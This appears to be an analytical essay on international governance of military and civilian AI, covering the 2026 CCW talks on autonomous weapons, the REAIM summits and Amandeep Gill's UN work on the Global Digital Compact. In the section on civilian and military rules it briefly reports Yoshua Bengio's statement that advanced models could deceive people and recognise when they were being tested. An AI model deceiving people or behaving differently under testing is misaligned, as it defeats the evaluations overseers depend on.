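Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal meetings. A clear majority backed the idea of a binding protocol early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to the wording after that:

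- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" stood in the draft as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument that would presumably be a protocol, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
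- At about two on Saturday morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States had helped weaken the text during the week, but in Løvold's account the last objections came from Russia.

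The states finished on 21 November with two years to develop an instrument whose legal force they had not decided. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, presented this as a success, telling reporters that multilateral diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results", according to the Reuters story in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he says that the next stage should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate.

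Others saw the outcome as a failure. Løvold argues that the process commits nobody to anything and lets Russia and the United States veto any binding rule. Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing". The Future of Life Institute concluded in the subtitle of *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), "We must take the issue elsewhere." But a diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result "could have been much worse".

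Both readings are partly right. States have moved from collecting elements of an instrument to producing the instrument itself, which is progress, though not much for three years. The change of verb may matter less than the campaigners feared. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted the convention in 2024. But the Geneva mandate specifies only an instrument, not a convention, so in 2028 a single state can still insist that it be voluntary.

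The outcome counts against both Gill's sequence and his critics. If agreeing on principles had satisfied the demand for law, the number of states asking for law should have fallen, but it didn't. Yet after seven years of shared principles, the main opponents were still unwilling to negotiate. In 2026, as when Gill was chair, a few powerful states were opposed and a rule let any one of them block negotiations. His essay doesn't propose a way around this.

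The campaigners' alternative is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did with landmines in the 1990s. Such a treaty could have strong rules and perhaps a hundred members, but it would give up what Gill most valued about the CCW, the presence of every country with serious AI capabilities.

### The summits on military AI

If governments accept principles more easily than law, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) should show it. They are limited to voluntary measures and cover every military use of AI, including software that helps people choose targets. Scientists and other specialists attend alongside officials. Each country can choose whether to sign a text, so the summits don't need consensus.

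The Netherlands hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries signed a "blueprint for action", according to Klare and Liang. It calls for national strategies, principles and laws "as appropriate", and suggests safeguards against malfunctions and biased data. Even so, about 30 of the countries present did not sign. One of them was China, which had joined the call to action in The Hague. Its foreign ministry gave no reason.

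The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration, among them Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Ukraine. China again did not sign, and neither did the United States, which had signed in Seoul.

Fear of being bound by a treaty cannot fully explain why these governments did not sign, because signing would have created no legal obligation. Gill recommends principles partly because they should be possible when trust is low. The summits suggest that low trust, or a wish to keep every option open, can prevent voluntary commitments too.

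## The essay beside Gill's later work at the United Nations

When the essay came out in June 2019, Gill was running the secretariat of the UN's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which delivered its report the same month. He then led I-DAIR, a Geneva research collaborative on digital health and AI. In June 2022 he became UN Secretary-General António Guterres's technology envoy, and his title is now Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

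In the Carnegie Council interview of February 2023, Gill said that as envoy he gives companies and campaigners a single point of contact at the UN, which many of them find bewildering. He also works on the governance of digital technology and its use for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, hunger, health and other areas. Different officials handle arms control, and when the interview turned to Russia's conduct in Ukraine, Gill said that military and security issues were "no longer my remit". His UN work is therefore a better test of the essay's ideas about governing AI in general than of its claims about war.

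### Norms without a treaty

The essay treats soft law as a starting point, but it became most of Gill's work at the UN. The main product is the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles and commitments on digital technology that states adopted by consensus in September 2024. In the interview, which took place before the negotiations began, Gill explained that treaties are difficult at the UN and new norms take time, so he asked whether states could "refresh our thinking on norms without getting into that". His models were the UN's compacts on refugees and migration, which brought governments and others together every few years to discuss how to carry out existing norms.

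The regular meetings add to the essay, in which Gill recommended principles but wrote little about what should happen after states agreed on them. By 2023 he had seen what became of the Geneva principles. A couple of years after their adoption, he took part in an IEEE exercise that found armed forces referring to them. He counted this as an impact, though armed forces can refer to principles without changing their weapons. He also admitted that there was no way to check, apart from the weapons reviews that some countries conduct, and warned that "people will get tired of principles by themselves".

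Gill compared weapons with medicine. A regulator certifies an algorithm that helps doctors diagnose patients, but the algorithm keeps learning and its performance changes, so it eventually needs recertification. The same is true of weapons, but no international body does for them what the Food and Drug Administration does for American medicine. Gill wanted at least a place where countries could compare experiences, including "the duds and the mishaps", and again cited the leaked idea of nuclear locks.

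By July 2024 Gill was more openly worried about voluntary commitments. In the TIME interview *Amandeep Singh Gill*, he recommends a mix of soft and hard norms because hard ones are difficult to negotiate, but adds that if commitments are only voluntary, "the accountability gap increases". The Compact he was promoting at the time was not legally binding. Docherty and Moyes made much the same complaint about the Geneva principles in 2019.

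### What the panel and the Dialogue may do

In the Compact, states agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Minkara, the panel was the idea of the High-level Advisory Body on AI. That body had 39 members from governments, companies and universities when it started work in October 2023, among them Gill and Mira Murati, then at OpenAI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the rules for the panel and the Dialogue.

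The scientific panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms and speak for themselves, not for their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Their report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they could presumably tell governments that a safety test is unreliable but not that the law should require a better one. The Assembly gave them no power to inspect a company or demand its data.

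The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, held alongside other UN events and open to companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments. Participants can discuss subjects such as safety, human rights, human oversight and whether different countries' rules are compatible. Two co-chairs write a summary, as Gill did in Geneva, but participants do not negotiate a text and no agreed conclusions accompany the summary. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in May 2027, have the harder task of consulting governments and seeking "common understandings" on priorities, which will feed into a review of the Compact. At that review, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

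Much of this follows the essay's plan to build shared understanding before making rules. The Dialogue's mandate includes sharing "best practices and lessons learned", which is close to Gill's wording in 2019. But he had in mind small, informal meetings, and in 2023 he still wanted "a safe setting" for professionals. The Dialogue takes place in an open hall, and an engineer is unlikely to describe an embarrassing failure there in front of ministers and competitors. It may help countries understand one another's rules, but it seems a poor place for disclosures as candid as the leak about nuclear locks.

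The UN work does more to address the essay's complaint that companies were absent from the discussions. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and the philanthropist Melinda Gates chaired the digital cooperation panel. Gill argues for including such people because governments speak for their companies only in theory, while in practice foreign ministries send diplomats who may never have consulted the ministries that handle technology. He also told TIME that people from companies may leave a meeting understanding a problem and fix it without mentioning it to governments that might "pick up the regulatory pen". This may well happen, but such unreported fixes would be almost impossible to confirm.

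A modest form of tiered governance also appears in Gill's later work. In *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*, Cheney (2026) quotes Gill as wanting to learn how companies govern AI day to day, because "sometimes the national legislation is missing". In that case, the industry tier substitutes for the national one.

### From eleven countries to all of them

The essay is mainly about the eleven capable countries, which Gill suggests in the abstract may need new ways of building trust. At the UN, he argues for including everyone. "A few countries, a few institutions with partial membership, can't do this," he told TIME. According to Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, Gill told the first Dialogue in July 2026 that AI was too consequential for a few to shape.

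Gill need not have changed his mind. A limit on weapons has to include the countries that can build them, and adding a hundred that cannot strengthens it only a little. Civilian AI affects people everywhere, including in countries that will only ever buy it, and rules written by eleven governments could easily overlook those people. One of Gill's examples is a chilli farmer who needs reliable advice in a local language. He also told Cheney that developing countries feel they missed earlier industrial revolutions and "don't want to miss this one."

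Including every country does not guarantee that the most powerful ones will cooperate. The Assembly adopted the rules for both bodies without a vote in August 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's record. Six months later the United States demanded a vote on the panel's 40 members. The result was 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" and said the UN should focus on its core missions, such as peace and human rights.

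Some other capable states did not share this objection. The European Union welcomed the panel in a statement on behalf of its members and several other countries, including Canada, Israel and South Korea. China asked the panel to give priority to helping countries build their own capacity. But the United States did object, and its rivalry with China was the one that worried Gill most in 2019. He had been hopeful as recently as July 2024, when he told TIME that the two countries had each sponsored a UN resolution on AI and supported the other's. He saw a chance to avoid a cold war over AI and compared it with the disarmament talks of the mid-1950s in London, where he thinks the great powers missed an opportunity to prevent the nuclear arms race. The American vote suggests that a forum for everyone cannot replace the talks between rivals that the essay recommended, though it does not prove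 that the chance has gone.

### Civilian AI and military rules

In the essay's abstract, Gill predicts that civilian uses of AI "will shape views on norm setting and arms control", much as nuclear energy and the peaceful use of space have influenced talks on nuclear weapons and missiles.

The General Assembly treated civilian and military AI separately. The resolution that founded the panel and the Dialogue confined them to "the non-military domain". An earlier General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, does not cover civilian AI. If a vision program mistakes a bus for a lorry in fog, the panel can discuss what this means for driverless cars but not for military drones.

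This closes the direct route from civilian to military rules but leaves an indirect one, because much of the technology is the same. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, told the first Dialogue that tests had shown advanced models could deceive people and recognise when they were being tested. Any army that relies on tests before deploying a model has reason to worry about that. Gill expected this sort of influence in 2023, when he said that progress in fields such as health might have "collateral benefits" for more difficult areas. His prediction was about views, which can spread without a mandate.

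The separation weakens the nuclear comparison more. Civilian nuclear energy shaped arms control largely because governments made a bargain that linked the two. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material, and in return are entitled to share in peaceful nuclear technology. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can prepare a similar bargain for AI while its mandate excludes military uses. In any case, Gill argues in NDTV's *AI Reshaping Jobs. It Needs Rules, Not Panic* that the world is not ready for an AI version of the treaty.

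The separation fits Gill's hope in 2019 that companies would talk more freely away from the killer-robot debate, but the mandate also excludes the military use of civilian technology, which he wanted them to discuss. At a UN session in June 2026, states were still divided over which forum should set rules for military AI, according to NDTV.

### Guterres's deadline and Gill's own words

Guterres himself went beyond the civilian limit by raising killer robots at the first Dialogue. He has publicly opposed such weapons since at least 2018, when he did so in a speech that Gill cites in the essay's notes. In 2023 he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly appealed for new rules. According to Stop Killer Robots, they repeated the appeal to representatives of 96 states in New York in May 2025 and called for a legally binding instrument by 2026.

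In July 2026 Guterres said that machines which kill without human control and judgement "must be banned by international law", as Common Dreams reports. His demand is narrower than the word "banned" can suggest. In August 2026 he and the Red Cross president jointly appealed for a combination of prohibitions and restrictions rather than a blanket ban, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026). They called the November CCW conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules. That conference left the legal force of any instrument undecided, so Guterres will not get his treaty by the end of the year.

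Gill works for Guterres, but his own statements are more cautious than the Secretary-General's. When the 2023 interviewers asked about progress towards binding rules, he described Guterres's position and then said for himself that "time is of the essence" and that the talks should lead to "actions and outcomes". He did not say the outcome should be a treaty. At an energy conference in Abu Dhabi, he urged governments to keep human oversight of weapons and hold the soldiers who select targets accountable. He again attributed the 2026 deadline to Guterres, according to SİA's *AI growth could lead to dangerously autonomous weapons, UN official warns*, which relays a report by the Russian state agency TASS.

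His clearest answer came in the NDTV interview, shortly before India's AI summit in February 2026. Asked whether AI should be allowed to decide who lives or dies on the battlefield, he said that weapons which do so "without any human involvement" should "be avoided". NDTV presents this as a demand for immediate legal limits, but a government could avoid such weapons without a law. He again attributed the call for a ban to Guterres.

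The UN leadership's position is that states should conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Gill personally opposes weapons that kill with no human involvement, but he does not ask for a treaty by a particular date in any of these statements. This is consistent with the essay, where he writes that binding norms will "eventually" be necessary. He may also be holding back because disarmament is another department's responsibility, so the statements are poor evidence of what he privately wants.

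### Too slow, and too weak

Wendell Wallach, who conducted the 2023 interview with Kaspersen, doubted that the UN was the right place for this work. He had testified as an expert at the first Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in 2014. By 2023 he worried that societies adopt new technologies so quickly that it becomes almost impossible to change them afterwards. He also thought that some companies were more powerful than all but a few states, and that few states understood the technology. He suggested that new institutions should perhaps be outside the UN.

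Gill answered that giving every country a say takes time, but that good preparation, outside experts and flexible use of the rules can reduce the delay. No other forum includes every country, and the UN already has agreed standards in human rights law and the development goals. A good arrangement in one region would do little for the next billion people to come online in Africa, South Asia and Latin America. He conceded that the UN reflects the world of 1945, and that it needs to ask how many data scientists it has and whether its agencies are competing for money instead of working together.

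The record since then supports Wallach on speed. By Gill's account, states called in October 2022 for the summit that would adopt the Compact. The first Dialogue, a two-day discussion, was held in July 2026, almost four years later. The panel was quicker, issuing a public warning in June 2026, four months after its members took office. Its warning that AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt" also lends Wallach some support.

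In his answer on corporate power, Gill explains why companies should attend the Dialogue but not how the UN could make them do anything. At the Dialogue, Guterres asked countries to adopt a pledge that no company would release an AI system accessible to children without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight, but the Dialogue has no means of enforcing it.

Wallach's hardest question was whether any guidelines on autonomous weapons can work if a major power such as Russia endorses humanitarian law in Geneva and commits war crimes in Ukraine. Gill replied that professional armed forces everywhere have an interest in upholding the law. That may be true of many of them, but it does not help when a government orders its forces to ignore the law.

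*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, assesses the Dialogue more sympathetically. Like Gill, it says that including everyone makes the forum legitimate but also makes substantial agreement harder to reach. It credits the first Dialogue with establishing a process, testing the format and finding areas of broad agreement, and singles out the protection of children among the themes in the co-chairs' 18-page summary. According to the paper, whether this becomes a common political position depends on the work governments do before they meet again on 3 and 4 May 2027.

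Even the inclusiveness may be less secure than it looks. Schoemaker (2026), who works at the UN's own university, warns in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that a little-noticed procedural decision about the scope of the 2027 review could determine how much influence poorer countries have. A new Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027 and may have little say if governments have already settled the scope by then.
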